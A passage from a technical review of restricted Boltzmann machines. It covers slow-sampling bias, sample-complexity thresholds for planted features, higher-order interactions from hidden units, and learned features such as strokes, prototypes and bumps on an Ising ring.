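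The slow chain's lag also explains why the leading eigenvalue grows too large, as described in the previous section. For γ = 0.5, η = 8 and c = 1, the planted strength at time t, before the negative phase matters, is

θ(t) = (c/γ)(1 − exp(−γt/2)) = 2(1 − exp(−t/4))

and the leading eigenvalue is θ + 1/(γηθ) = θ + 0.25/θ. It leaves the bulk at t = 1.15. A fast chain can condense from t = 2.77, when θ passes 1, and the negative phase then begins to hold the eigenvalue back until it settles at its correct value of 1.59. A slow chain has not condensed by then, so nothing holds the eigenvalue back. It passes 1.59 at t = 4.9 and continues towards 2.125. When the chain finally condenses, the eigenvalue slowly comes down again, but the overlap u ends below its correct value.

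During such a run, the model's distance from the teacher falls almost to the value that exact sampling would give, then rises and levels off at a higher value. Stopping early therefore helps when the sampler is slow. Tulinski and colleagues estimate the best stopping time from the early growth of the eigenvalue alone, so their estimate does not depend on the sampling rate. In their setting, stopping early gave no benefit when the chain kept pace with the changing weights, which suggests that the rise came from slow sampling rather than overfitting.

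The equations for the chain and the weights are again heuristic, though Tulinski and colleagues expect them to be exact for very large N. They agreed with simulations of 4,000 variables in four cases, but those simulations used γ = 0.5, which is outside the window where the critical rate exists, so they do not test the critical rate. The chains in the theory start with a small overlap with the data. A chain that starts from noise can take much longer to condense, and the delay grows with N. The overshoot and the late fall in overlap also appeared in models of protein sequences, but neither that experiment nor the one on small RBMs located the phase boundaries.

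### A procedure for checking a trained model

The first check compares how much the samples and the weights' leading singular vector each overlap with the planted direction. For N = 1000, chance gives an overlap of about 0.03 for each. If only the singular vector's overlap is well above chance, the model may be in the phase with a hidden feature, or the chains may not have condensed yet. Samples that cluster along some other direction could reflect noise in the weights or chains stuck in one place. The next two checks separate these explanations.

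One check is to sample the model for as many steps as in training, then for ten and a hundred times as many, and compare the overlaps, the variances along the leading directions and the share of samples in each cluster. If these quantities keep changing, the training chains were too short and the weights are probably biased. In the Gaussian example above, sampling for five times as long was enough to reveal the error, because the variance rose from 4 to 9.

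The next check is to run one set of chains from training examples and another from random noise. Chains started only from the data can be very misleading. In a single-pattern model with K = 0.9, which does not condense, a chain that starts at a training example with overlap 0.86 still has an overlap of 0.65 after one step. The overlap takes about 15 steps to fall to 0.1, the typical value for this model at N = 1000. At K = 1.5, the chain from the data stays near 0.86, and the chain from noise reaches an overlap of similar size, with either sign, within about ten steps. If the two sets still disagree after long runs, neither gives a reliable average, and the model needs a better sampler, such as parallel trajectory tempering. Agreement is good evidence that the samples are representative, but not proof, because both sets can miss the same cluster.

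If either check fails, the model needs retraining with more steps per update or a lower learning rate before its weights can be interpreted. If both pass and the feature is still missing from the samples, raising β in small steps can reveal it. A feature that appears slightly above β = 1 was already in the weights, and weaker weight decay should make it visible at β = 1. If the samples instead condense on an unfamiliar direction, retraining on the same data with different random starting weights and different noise will reproduce that direction only if it comes from the data rather than the noise.

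## How many examples a feature needs

So far, the theory of training has mostly used exact averages over the teacher's distribution. A real training set has only M examples of N variables, so its leading principal direction can be pure noise, as in the shuffled control dataset. Whether a student finds a planted feature depends on the sample ratio α = M/N and on how strong the feature is relative to the noise.

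Researchers study this with a teacher-student calculation. They draw a planted vector at random, generate M = αN examples from it, train a student on them, and compute the overlap between the learned vector and the planted one. They let M and N grow together while α stays fixed. In this limit the overlap no longer varies between datasets, so it is a function of α and can have a sharp threshold.

### One planted direction

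The simplest teacher is the spiked covariance model with one planted direction. Let ρ be the extra variance along it, so that the variance is 1 + ρ in the planted direction and 1 in all others. (In the earlier notation, ρ = λ².) The student computes the leading principal direction of the examples. A standard result in random matrix theory gives its squared overlap with the planted direction for large N:

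overlap² = (1 − 1/(αρ²)) / (1 + 1/(αρ)) if αρ² > 1, and 0 otherwise

Statisticians call the change at αρ² = 1 the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. The table gives the squared overlap for three strengths.

| Sample ratio α | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

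At α = 2, a feature with ρ = 1 gives a squared overlap of 0.33, or an overlap of 0.58. With ρ = 0.6, αρ² is only 0.72 and the overlap is zero, apart from the chance value of about 0.03 for N = 1000. Because ρ is squared in αρ², a feature with half the extra variance needs four times as many examples.

A rough argument explains the threshold. The covariance matrix computed from M examples is the true one plus sampling noise of about 1/√M in each entry. An N × N symmetric matrix of such noise has eigenvalues in a band between about ±2√(N/M) = ±2/√α. As in the spherical Boltzmann machine, a planted direction of strength ρ pushes an eigenvalue out of this band if ρ is more than half the band's upper edge, which gives ρ > 1/√α, or αρ² > 1.

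The student can find the direction with far fewer examples than it would need to measure any single correlation. With N = 1000, M = 2000 and ρ = 1, the planted correlation between two variables is typically about 0.001, while the sampling error is about 0.022. The feature can't be detected from one pair of variables, but the student can combine evidence from all 499,500 pairs because their planted correlations depend on the same 1,000 numbers.

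Near the threshold, a real direction is hard to distinguish from noise by its eigenvalue. In this example, the sample variance along the leading direction is 3.0, compared with 2.9 for pure noise. A researcher working with real data could easily dismiss this direction as noise, although its overlap with the planted feature is 0.58.

### What maximum likelihood training achieves

Xu and colleagues show that the threshold number of examples is the same for an RBM as for principal component analysis. The RBM could in principle have needed more, because its likelihood has many stationary points and its hidden units respond nonlinearly. They maximise their simplified likelihood with an algorithm based on approximate message passing, a family of iterative methods whose average behaviour can be tracked exactly for large N. The algorithm's fixed points are exactly the stationary points of this likelihood.

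While the weights are small, each hidden unit responds in proportion to its input, and the algorithm is equivalent to the power method, which finds the leading principal direction by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the covariance matrix. The state with no overlap therefore becomes unstable at αρ² = 1, where ρ is that of the strongest planted direction. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier result that no method can distinguish the signal from the noise below this point, so they call the RBM optimal for detection. The threshold doesn't depend on whether the student has as many hidden units as there are planted directions.

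Besides the small, fixed hidden layer that the simplified likelihood assumes, the proofs require the visible units to have independent, bounded priors with mean zero and variance 1. The hidden units need a bounded prior too, which excludes Gaussian priors, though Xu and colleagues expect the boundedness condition to be technical. Their description of the stationary points also assumes that the algorithm converges. They prove that this description applies to the global optimum for one hidden unit and one planted direction, and conjecture that it does in the other cases.

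The equations proved for ordinary gradient descent give the overlap after any fixed number of steps, but the evidence for the threshold comes from simulations. These used 8,000 examples of 4,000 variables, with two planted directions, one at half the amplitude of the other. Gradient descent and the message-passing algorithm, both started from random weights, reached nearly the same overlaps, which became nonzero near the predicted amplitude of 2^(−1/4) ≈ 0.84. The weaker direction has a quarter of the extra variance, so it would need 16 times as many examples per variable. The theory has a gap for random starts, because the overlap may take about log N steps to become visible, while the equations cover only a number of steps that does not grow with N.

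Above the threshold, an RBM may also be able to separate two planted directions of equal strength, something principal component analysis can't do. Xu and colleagues find a stationary point of the RBM's likelihood where each hidden unit aligns with a different planted direction. They conjecture that this point is the best solution, but warn that training from an uninformed start may not reach it.

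### Strong and weak features

Huang and Toyoizumi (2016), in *Unsupervised feature learning from finite data by message passing*, studied a teacher RBM with a single ±1 hidden unit. Its weights are βξ_i/√N, where every ξ_i is ±1, so the extra variance along the feature is β² and the threshold is

α_c = 1/β⁴

The student knows that the entries are ±1 and uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each vector ξ given the examples:

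P(ξ | data) ∝ Π_a cosh( (β/√N) Σ_i ξ_i v_i^a )

where v^a is example a. The examples now play the part that patterns play in a Hopfield network, and the unknown feature plays the part of the spins. Huang and Toyoizumi estimated the probability of each entry by message passing, in which the examples and the entries repeatedly update one another's estimates.

In simulations with 100 visible units, the overlap at β = 1 was nearly perfect once α exceeded 10. At β = 0.5 the threshold is α = 16, or 1,600 examples for a vector of 100 signs. At β = 2 it is 1/16, or about six examples. Huang and Toyoizumi conclude that a salient feature needs only a few examples and a weak one needs a number proportional to N. Strictly, the number is proportional to N for any fixed β, and β affects only the constant.

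The number of examples needed stops growing with N when the teacher is above its condensation threshold. In the single-pattern data with β = 1.5, every example has an overlap of 0.86 with the pattern or its reverse. If we flip three examples as needed so that they agree with one another, then take the majority value of each entry, the result has an overlap of about 0.97, whether N is a thousand or a million.

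More variables can reduce the number of examples needed. In *Statistical mechanics of unsupervised feature learning in a restricted Boltzmann machine*, Huang (2018) held each weight at 0.1 while increasing N, so β = 0.1√N. The threshold M = N/β⁴ is then 10,000/N, which is 100 examples for N = 100 and 10 for N = 1,000. In his simulations, larger networks gave better overlaps for the same number of examples, though the gain levelled off at around 1,000 variables.

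Huang also estimated β from MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1 and got about 21.5, which puts the threshold far below one example. With 784 pixels, this β means that a typical pixel agrees with the feature, up to an overall sign, about 82% of the time. Part of that agreement probably has little to do with digit shapes, because most pixels in any MNIST image are black and the model has no biases to account for this. The average image alone would therefore look like a strong feature.

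The kind of hidden unit that generates the data matters as well. Barra and colleagues calculated thresholds for their family of units between ±1 (Ω = 0) and Gaussian (Ω = 1). For a single pattern below the condensation threshold, in a teacher with weights √(β/N) ξ_i, their result amounts to an extra variance of

ρ = β(1 − βΩ²) / (1 − βΩ)²

and the threshold is again α = 1/ρ². For β = 0.8 and 2,000 spins, the size of their simulations, the formula gives the following.

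| Hidden unit | Extra variance ρ | Threshold α | Examples for N = 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (Ω = 1) | 4.0 | 0.0625 | 125 |
| Halfway (Ω = 0.5) | 1.78 | 0.316 | 633 |
| ±1 (Ω = 0) | 0.8 | 1.56 | 3,125 |

A Gaussian hidden unit sometimes takes large values, and the examples generated then follow the pattern closely. The difference between the rows therefore comes from the data as much as from the student. The simulated overlaps rose near the predicted thresholds. Barra and colleagues add that training an RBM or applying principal component analysis gives the same threshold as their Bayesian student.

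A Bayesian student has to assume a value for β, and a wrong value makes it less accurate. Huang's student did best when it assumed the teacher's β of 0.8, and worse at 0.9 or 1.2 times that value. If the assumed β is much too large, the student can freeze onto vectors unrelated to the feature even with enough examples, a state physicists call a spin glass. Some theoretical papers conclude that learning fails in the limit of very large β, but Xu and colleagues point out that this limit differs from maximum likelihood. In the Bayesian calculations, β sets the scale of the weights in advance, whereas an RBM trained by maximum likelihood learns the length of its weight vectors.

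### Does learning start suddenly?

The overlap rises gradually from zero at α = 1/β⁴, so this transition is continuous. Huang and Toyoizumi argued that there is also a discontinuous one. They tracked the entropy as examples were added. The entropy here is roughly the logarithm of the number of vectors still compatible with the examples, divided by N. With no examples, all 2^N vectors are candidates and the entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. In their calculation, the entropy fell below zero while the message passing was still converging. A negative entropy would mean fewer than one candidate, which is impossible, so they inferred that a discontinuous transition must happen before that point.

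Huang developed the argument with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics for averaging log Z over random datasets. He found that the entropy before the student has learned anything is ln 2 − αβ²/2, which reaches zero at α = 1.39/β². If β is above 0.85, the continuous threshold comes first, and Huang considers it correct. For weaker features, the entropy reaches zero first, and he expects a sudden transition instead. At β = 0.5, for example, the entropy reaches zero at α = 5.5, well below the continuous threshold of 16.

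There is good reason to doubt this. Huang computes the entropy as log Z − β d(log Z)/dβ, which is correct only when the log-probability of each candidate is proportional to β, apart from a constant. Here it is a sum of log cosh terms. The smallest possible case already goes wrong. With one visible spin, two examples and β = 2, the candidates ξ = +1 and ξ = −1 are equally likely, so the entropy is 0.69. The formula gives

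ln 2 + 2 ln cosh(2) − 4 tanh(2) = −0.51

Computing the entropy directly from the probabilities gives about ln 2 − αβ⁴/4 for a weak feature. At the continuous threshold the entropy is still 0.44, so candidates remain.

Huang and Toyoizumi's second student, which replaces log cosh(x) with x²/2 as in a Hopfield network, supports this reading. Its log-probabilities are proportional to β², so the corresponding formula is valid, and they found no negative entropy for it. They saw the same contrast between the two students on MNIST, as expected if the formula were the cause. The evidence therefore favours a single, continuous transition for one planted feature.

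The doubt about the entropy does not affect the results on overlap or computing time. Message passing converged quickly with few examples, slowly near the threshold, and quickly again with many. At β = 1, the peak number of iterations grew in proportion to N over the sizes tested. An experimenter who picks a sample ratio close to the threshold should therefore expect long runs and check that a low overlap isn't caused by stopping too early.

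### More hidden units than features

Suppose the teacher has several uncorrelated patterns and the student has a different number of hidden units. For ±1 units and a fixed number of patterns, replica calculations show that the problem separates into single-unit problems, each with the threshold 1/β⁴. The student therefore needs no more examples to learn four patterns from one teacher than to learn one.

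If the student has more hidden units than the teacher, one hidden unit aligns with each pattern and the others settle in directions that have no overlap with any pattern. If the student has fewer, it learns only some of the patterns. In other, worse solutions, two hidden units share a pattern and each matches it less well. Simulated students with real-valued weights usually avoided these solutions, but sometimes stayed near one when the learning rate fell too quickly.

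The aligned subset resembles a "winning ticket" in the lottery ticket hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller one that would do about as well as the full network if trained alone from the same starting weights. A simple test in the RBM is to train a student with eight hidden units on data from a teacher with four patterns, keep the four hidden units whose weight vectors end up longest, reset them to their starting values and train them again. In simulations with 512 visible units, this reduced student at first learned faster than a four-unit student with new random weights.

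The advantage was temporary, since both students eventually reached the same overlap. The chosen units had only small overlaps with the patterns at the start, so they did not already match the patterns by chance. The test therefore supports the hypothesis's claim about faster training, but in a setting where any student with four hidden units could learn the patterns.

### Correlated features

When the teacher's patterns overlap, the student learns their common part from fewer examples than it needs to tell them apart. Take two patterns with overlap c and a teacher with ±1 hidden units. The teacher's hidden units are then correlated too, with correlation d = tanh(β²c). The extra variance is

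β²(1 + c)(1 + d) along the sum of the patterns, and β²(1 − c)(1 − d) along their difference

For β = 1 and c = 0.3, d is 0.291 and the two values are 1.68 and 0.50. Principal component analysis finds a direction when αρ² > 1, so it finds the sum from α = 0.36 and the difference only from α = 4.1. For N = 1000, the sum needs about 355 examples and the difference about 4,060. Without the overlap, each direction would need 1,000.

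A Bayesian student that assumes uncorrelated patterns starts later, at α = 0.60. The more cautious student does worse here because its prior treats two similar weight vectors as an unlikely coincidence. As α increases further, replica calculations predict three regimes:

1. Both hidden units learn the same vector, which overlaps equally with the two patterns.
2. The hidden units learn different vectors, but each still overlaps equally with both patterns.
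3. Each hidden unit matches one pattern.

This sequence resembles the cascade during training, where an RBM first learned what two patterns had in common and separated them only after more training. Here the separation requires more data, and a student trained on too few examples will stay in the first regime however long it trains. Two hidden units with identical weights may therefore mean that there are too few examples or that training stopped too soon.

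Stronger correlation lowers the first threshold and raises the last one. So with two patterns and a fixed number of examples, the theory predicts that increasing c can push the student back from the third regime to the second and reduce its overlap with the individual patterns. The theory predicts the same drop for three patterns, but simulations did not show a significant one. The replica calculation is only approximate for a student with the wrong prior.

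### Splitting hidden units to train faster

A student in the first regime uses several hidden units where one would suffice. A wide network can pass through the same state during training, as Thériault and Tantari found earlier for dense associative memories. Their network has at most one active hidden unit at a time. The data lie on a sphere, and each hidden unit represents a cluster of points around its own weight vector. Copying a hidden unit and giving each copy half of the original's prior probability makes the network wider without changing its distribution. If the narrow network was at a stationary point, the wide one is too.

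Whether the copies then separate depends on how wide each cluster is in the model. A Gaussian cluster in one dimension shows the mechanism. Let its centre be 0 and its variance 1/β, and move the two copies to +δ and −δ. The log-probability of a data point x changes by

ln cosh(βδx) − βδ²/2 ≈ (βδ²/2)(βx² − 1)

The average of this over the data in the cluster is positive when their variance exceeds 1/β. Separating the copies therefore improves the fit when β is large, because the model's clusters are then narrower than the data. When β is small, separating them worsens the fit, so they stay together. Thériault and Tantari's proof that the copied solution is unstable also requires a large enough β.

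Their proof applies when there are many examples for each pattern and each variable. With fewer examples, their equations multiply each overlap by x/(1 + √(1 + x²)), where x is proportional to M/(P*N) and P* is the number of the teacher's patterns. This factor is 0.41 at x = 1 and 0.90 at x = 10. Unlike the earlier students with a few uncorrelated patterns, a student learning many distinct patterns therefore needs more data to learn each one accurately.

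Growing a network step by step saves computation because most of the early updates involve only a few hidden units. Pushing the copies apart after each split also saves the time that random differences between the wide network's hidden units would otherwise take to grow.

Training a wide network all at once can also waste hidden units. On MNIST, a network with 1,000 hidden units and β = 18 classified 91% of digits correctly, and many of its weight vectors stayed noisy. Lowering β to 6 produced cleaner but less varied weight vectors and reduced accuracy to 79%. A modified loss that let β grow slowly during training raised accuracy to 96%. In the Gaussian example, a slowly growing β makes the clusters split one after another, starting with those along the directions of highest variance.

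### Learned features and fixed features

All these students adjust their weight vectors to the data. A cheaper alternative is to draw the hidden units' weight vectors at random, keep them fixed and learn only how much each hidden unit contributes to the energy:

E(x) = −Σ_j a_j φ(w_j · x)

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the student learns the coefficients a_j but not the vectors w_j. Very wide networks can behave almost like this even when training updates every weight, because each w_j barely moves from its starting value.

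Domingo-Enrich, Bietti and colleagues (2021), in *On Energy-Based Models with Overparametrized Shallow Neural Networks*, compared the two regimes for energies of this form. If the true energy depends on only a few directions in the data, how fast a feature-learning network improves with more examples depends on the number of those directions, called the intrinsic dimension. The fixed-feature network cannot adapt to those directions, so its rate of improvement depends on the full number of variables.

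Suppose the error falls as M^(−1/D), where M is the number of examples and D is the relevant dimension. Halving the error then takes 2^D times as many examples, which is 4 times as many if D = 2 but about a million times as many if D = 20.

Fixed features are at a disadvantage because random weight vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal to a planted direction. In 1,000 dimensions, a random weight vector typically has an overlap of 0.03 with the planted direction, and the chance that the overlap exceeds 0.5 is less than 1 in 10^60. A network with fixed features therefore has to build its response to that direction from a huge number of hidden units that barely respond to it, and estimate all their coefficients from the examples. A network that learns its features can turn a few weight vectors towards the direction and then only has to learn how the energy varies along it.

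The guarantee for feature learning applies to the best-fitting network, which gradient descent may not find. Finding that network is easier in the spiked covariance model, because the planted direction already appears in the pairwise correlations and the first steps of training amplify it. For the 3-spin data with a single coupling, the covariance matrix is the identity, so the correlations contain no direction for the first steps to amplify, however many examples there are.

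## Features that pairwise correlations miss

Principal component analysis uses only the covariance matrix, so it cannot distinguish two datasets with the same covariance matrix. For example, suppose we start with any distribution over three ±1 spins and add δ s_1 s_2 s_3 to the probability of each state, with δ small enough that no probability becomes negative. This changes the average of s_1 s_2 s_3 by 8δ, but the average of each spin and the average product of each pair stay the same.

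In the table, distribution A gives every pair of spins a correlation of 0.25, and distribution B adds a three-spin term with δ = 0.09.

| Spins equal to −1 | Number of states | Probability of each in A | Probability of each in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.219 | 0.309 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.094 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.094 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.219 | 0.129 |

The leading principal direction of both A and B is (1, 1, 1), with a variance of 1.5. But samples with exactly one −1 make up 28% of A and about 1% of B. A fully visible Boltzmann machine trained on B would learn A, because A is the only distribution with pairwise couplings that matches B's averages and correlations. A model needs a coupling among all three spins to learn the difference.

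### The couplings that one hidden unit creates

A ±1 hidden unit with a bias can supply this coupling. As in the earlier sections, it adds log cosh(x + c) to the log-probability of the visible spins, where x is its total input and c is its bias. Any function of three ±1 spins is a sum of a constant, a field on each spin, a coupling for each pair and one three-body coupling T. To find T, multiply the function by s_1 s_2 s_3 and average over the eight states:

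T = ⅛ Σ_s s_1 s_2 s_3 log cosh(x + c)

Suppose all three weights are 1 and the bias is 1. With no spins at −1, x + c is 4. With one, two or three spins at −1, it is 2, 0 or −2. The values of log cosh are 3.307, 1.325, 0 and 1.325, so

T = (3.307 − 3 × 1.325 + 3 × 0 − 1.325) / 8 = −0.249

The same method gives a coupling of 0.413 for each pair and a field of 0.413 on each spin. If the bias is zero, the three-body coupling vanishes by symmetry, so an RBM without biases cannot represent the 3-spin data.

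For small weights of size w and the same bias of 1, the pair couplings are about 0.42w² and the three-body coupling is about −0.64w³. At w = 0.1, these are about 0.004 and −0.0006. So an RBM that starts from small weights acquires pairwise couplings well before three-body couplings of similar size.

Several hidden units can combine to produce a three-body coupling with no pair couplings or fields. One example uses four hidden units, each with bias 1, whose weights are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Each unit contributes −0.249 to the three-body coupling, because the product of its weights is 1. Their contributions to each pair coupling and field have mixed signs and cancel exactly. The result is the 3-spin model of the earlier sections with T = −0.996, in which no two spins are correlated.

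### Four activation functions

How strongly a hidden unit couples its inputs depends on its activation function, which relates its typical value to its input. Di Sarra and Roudi compare four types of hidden unit. Linear units are Gaussian, and step units take the value 0 or 1. ReLU units are Gaussian but cannot be negative, and exponential units are counts (0, 1, 2, ...) that follow a Poisson distribution when disconnected.

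Their visible units are 0 or 1, so a three-way interaction is the coefficient of v_1 v_2 v_3 in the log-probability. If K(q) is what a hidden unit adds to the log-probability at input q, with K(0) = 0, its contribution is

I_123 = K(w_1 + w_2 + w_3) − K(w_1 + w_2) − K(w_1 + w_3) − K(w_2 + w_3) + K(w_1) + K(w_2) + K(w_3)

For one hidden unit with three weights of 1 and no bias, the formula and its counterparts for lower orders give the following.

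| Activation function | Field | Pair interaction | Three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Step | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| ReLU | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Exponential | 1.72 | 2.95 | 5.07 |

Linear units produce only pairwise interactions. Step, ReLU and exponential units produce interactions of every order, but those from step and ReLU units weaken as the order rises. For exponential units, the interaction is the product of e^w − 1 over the variables involved, so each added variable strengthens it if that variable's weight w exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the weights are random and Gaussian with mean w_0 and variance σ², the average interaction grows with order when w_0 + σ²/2 exceeds ln 2.

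Di Sarra and Roudi drew 500 random RBMs with 5 visible and 500 hidden units and checked whether the mean squared interaction fell with every increase in interaction order. It did in nearly all of them when the weights varied little. With exponential units, the share of RBMs showing this pattern dropped once the standard deviation of the weights reached about 0.45, but it stayed high with step and ReLU units. They inferred that training would rarely produce strong higher-order interactions except with exponential units.

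To test this, they trained RBMs with three visible and four hidden units, computing the gradient exactly from the target distribution to rule out problems from slow sampling or a small dataset. In one experiment, the target had a three-way interaction of about 1 and no other terms. With all four activation functions, the trained RBM's visible units were almost independent, and its divergence from the target was about 2% of the target's entropy.

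The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. With 0/1 units, a three-way interaction also creates pairwise correlations, because it raises the probability that all three units are on together. For an interaction of exactly 1, each pair has a correlation of 0.15. The divergence is 1.9% of the entropy for the best model with independent units and 0.35% for the best pairwise model. A result near 2% means the machines had not yet learned the pairwise correlations either.

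They may not have trained for long enough. The weights started at around 0.01 and trained for 2,500 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, which is 2.5 units of training time if each epoch was one ordinary gradient step. Once a step-unit machine matches the averages, its small weights grow at a rate of about 0.018 per unit of time (a quarter of the sum of the two relevant covariances), so they take about 38 units of time to double.

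Di Sarra and Roudi verified that suitable weights exist by finding some numerically for each activation function, although their own formula implies that a linear unit produces no three-way interaction. They suspect that training misses these weights because such solutions are rare among machines with weak weights. In another experiment, with eight hidden units and much larger starting weights, the exponential machine reproduced a target with strong higher-order interactions better than the step and ReLU machines did. However, the exponential machine's starting weights had w_0 + σ²/2 = 0.86, already in the regime where interactions grow with order. The comparison therefore shows that exponential units do better from a favourable start, but not that they would find such interactions from small weights.

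These experiments do not establish a general order in which interactions appear during training, and di Sarra and Roudi call for others to analyze the learning dynamics. They suggest that the scarcity of strong higher-order interactions could be one source of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks, including transformers, to learn low-order statistics first. The small-weight formulas above are another reason to expect low orders to come first.

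### Strokes and prototypes

An RBM trained on images has far too many interactions to inspect one by one, since the 784 pixels of an MNIST image form about 80 million triples. Researchers usually look at the hidden units instead. In *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Tubiana and Monasson (2016) trained an RBM with 400 ReLU hidden units on MNIST. Its weight vectors came to resemble pen strokes, each confined to a small part of the image. When the RBM generated a digit, about 240 hidden units were silent, about 20 were strongly active, and the rest were weakly active.

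Tubiana and Monasson call this regime the compositional phase, because the model composes each image from a moderate number of features. To count the strongly active units without choosing a cut-off, they compute

L = (Σ_a h_a³)² / Σ_a h_a⁶

If 20 units have the value 10 and 140 have the value 1, L is 20.3. With squares and fourth powers instead of cubes and sixth powers, the result would be 22.9, because the weak units would count for more.

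They worked out the conditions for this phase in RBMs with random weights, a fraction p of which are nonzero. The number of strongly active hidden units in this phase is proportional to 1/p. When weights are sparse, each hidden unit constrains only a few pixels, so many can be active without conflict. On MNIST, the estimated fraction of nonzero weights fell from 1 to about 0.1 during training, although the training objective did not reward sparsity.

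Even with sparsity, hidden units whose strokes are absent from an image receive small random inputs. Linear units pass these on to the visible layer as noise. A ReLU unit with a suitable threshold outputs zero instead, which allows a much larger hidden layer. Tubiana and Monasson estimate that for linear units with MNIST's sparsity, the ratio of hidden to visible units could be only about 0.0002, or less than one hidden unit for 784 pixels. Their trained machine had a ratio of 0.51.

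The remaining conditions concern the visible layer. The weights must be large enough for the active strokes to determine nearly every pixel, which physicists call a low effective temperature. The visible biases must also keep a suitable fraction of the pixels on. When these conditions are not met, the random RBM is in one of two other phases. In the ferromagnetic phase, one hidden unit dominates, as in a Hopfield network that has retrieved a pattern. In the spin-glass phase, all hidden units are weakly active, with no coherent feature.

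Tubiana and Monasson then trained about 100 RBMs on MNIST with different penalties on the weights. The number of active hidden units rose as the weights became sparser, in good agreement with the predicted 1/p. The overlaps between images and active weight vectors matched the theory only after the researchers allowed for differences between pixels, since pixels near the border have few connections. The theory covers random weights at zero temperature, so it explains which weights support the compositional phase but not how training produces them.

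The phase also depends on choices the researcher makes. In *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019) trained RBMs on lattice proteins, simplified proteins that fold on a grid. They found that the features combined in this way only when the hidden layer size and degree of sparsity were suitable. They also found that RBMs captured the underlying interactions better than principal component analysis and independent component analysis, and were less sensitive to the number of samples.

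In a dense associative memory, a hidden unit can represent a whole example instead of a part. *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016) replaced the square of each overlap in the Hopfield energy with a higher power n. If a state has an overlap of 0.8 with one stored vector and 0.4 with another, the first contributes 4 times as much to the energy at n = 2 and about a million times as much at n = 20. For large n, the nearest stored vector almost entirely determines the outcome, and training produces prototypes, which are typical examples of the data. For small n, many vectors contribute, and each represents a feature shared by many examples.

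Whether a network learns features or prototypes depends on more than the power n. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) found prototype behaviour in the traditional Hopfield network, which has n = 2, where Krotov and Hopfield had found only feature matching. Thériault and Tantari obtain prototypes by design, since their network allows at most one active hidden unit. When they trained it on MNIST with 25 hidden units, the weight vectors looked like whole digits.

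Both approaches can capture dependences among many pixels, but they use hidden units differently. A prototype network with 25 hidden units can represent 25 clusters, whereas there are about 10^33 ways to pick 20 active units out of 400, although most of these combinations would not look like digits. MNIST gives strokes in one model and whole digits in another, so the weight vectors depend on the model as well as the dataset.

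### Bumps on a ring of spins

The Ising model offers a test with a known answer, because its energy has couplings only between neighbouring spins. Harsh, Tubiana and colleagues (2019), in *'Place-cell' emergence and learning of invariant data with restricted Boltzmann machines*, used the one-dimensional version, in which N spins form a ring:

p(v) ∝ exp( β Σ_i v_i v_{i+1} )

The correlation between two spins a distance d apart falls as exp(−d/ξ), where the correlation length ξ = 1/ln(coth β) is 3.7 sites at β = 1. Every position on the ring is equivalent, so the principal directions are waves around the whole ring, and the leading one gives every spin the same weight.

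The weights of an RBM with one binary hidden unit first aligned with the leading direction, but then concentrated in a bump on one part of the ring. In one run with 100 spins and 10,000 examples, the bump was centred near site 68. When Harsh and colleagues varied β, the bump's width increased linearly with the correlation length, so the hidden unit had learned the distance over which the spins are correlated.

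The bump may look like evidence of a higher-order feature, but the data have only pairwise couplings. For small β, Harsh and colleagues derive the learning rule

dw_i/dt = β(w_{i−1} + w_{i+1}) − w_i Σ_k w_k² + w_i³

This is gradient ascent on

F = −½ Σ_{i<j} (w_i w_j − J_ij)²

where J_ij is β for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs. The hidden unit couples spins i and j with strength w_i w_j, and training looks for the weights whose couplings come closest to the true ones. If all the weights are equal, the hidden unit couples all 4,950 pairs of spins, although only 100 pairs are neighbours. A bump restricts the unwanted couplings to a small region. Compared with zero weights, the best uniform vector improves F by 1.01β² and the bump by about 1.1β². A perfect fit would improve it by 50β², so one hidden unit captures only a small part of the structure in either case.

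With three hidden units, the bumps settled roughly evenly around the ring, because overlapping ones would be redundant. With 100, they covered the ring. During very long training on a million examples, the bump of a single hidden unit wandered around the ring, and three bumps moved together, keeping their spacing. The likelihood barely depends on where the bumps are, so the position near site 68 doesn't mean that site is special.

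Harsh and colleagues also trained RBMs on a ring of 100 sites where each variable was one of ten angles instead of ±1, so a hidden unit could specialise in a direction as well as a location. Its weights depended on the angle when there were more than about 3,000 training examples, but they formed a bump in space only with more than about 50,000. Between these amounts, the model had learned the directional structure but not the spatial structure, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it never learns local features.

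D'Angelo and Böttcher (2020), in *Learning the Ising Model with Generative Neural Networks*, trained one network on samples of the two-dimensional Ising model at many temperatures and used a classifier to estimate the temperature of each generated sample. Their RBMs reproduced how the magnetisation, energy and correlations between spins change with temperature. Variational autoencoders, generative networks with a separate encoder and decoder, needed convolutional layers to model the correlations well. The RBMs did as well or better without such layers, and their samples covered the range of temperatures more evenly.

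The energy and the correlations are averages over pairs of spins, so they cannot show whether the RBM has learned spurious higher-order couplings. Comparing the heat capacity would be a stricter test, because it is proportional to the variance of the energy and so depends on averages of four spins.

### What a hidden unit is evidence for

Two hidden units can have large weights and yet together have no effect on the distribution of the visible spins. For example, suppose one unit has weights (1, 1) on two spins, the other has weights (1, −1), and neither has a bias. Their inputs are ±2 and 0 when the spins agree, and 0 and ±2 when they disagree. The sum of the two log cosh terms is therefore the same in all four states, so the visible spins are independent and unbiased. Yet someone who examined the hidden units separately would conclude that one detects agreement and the other detects disagreement.

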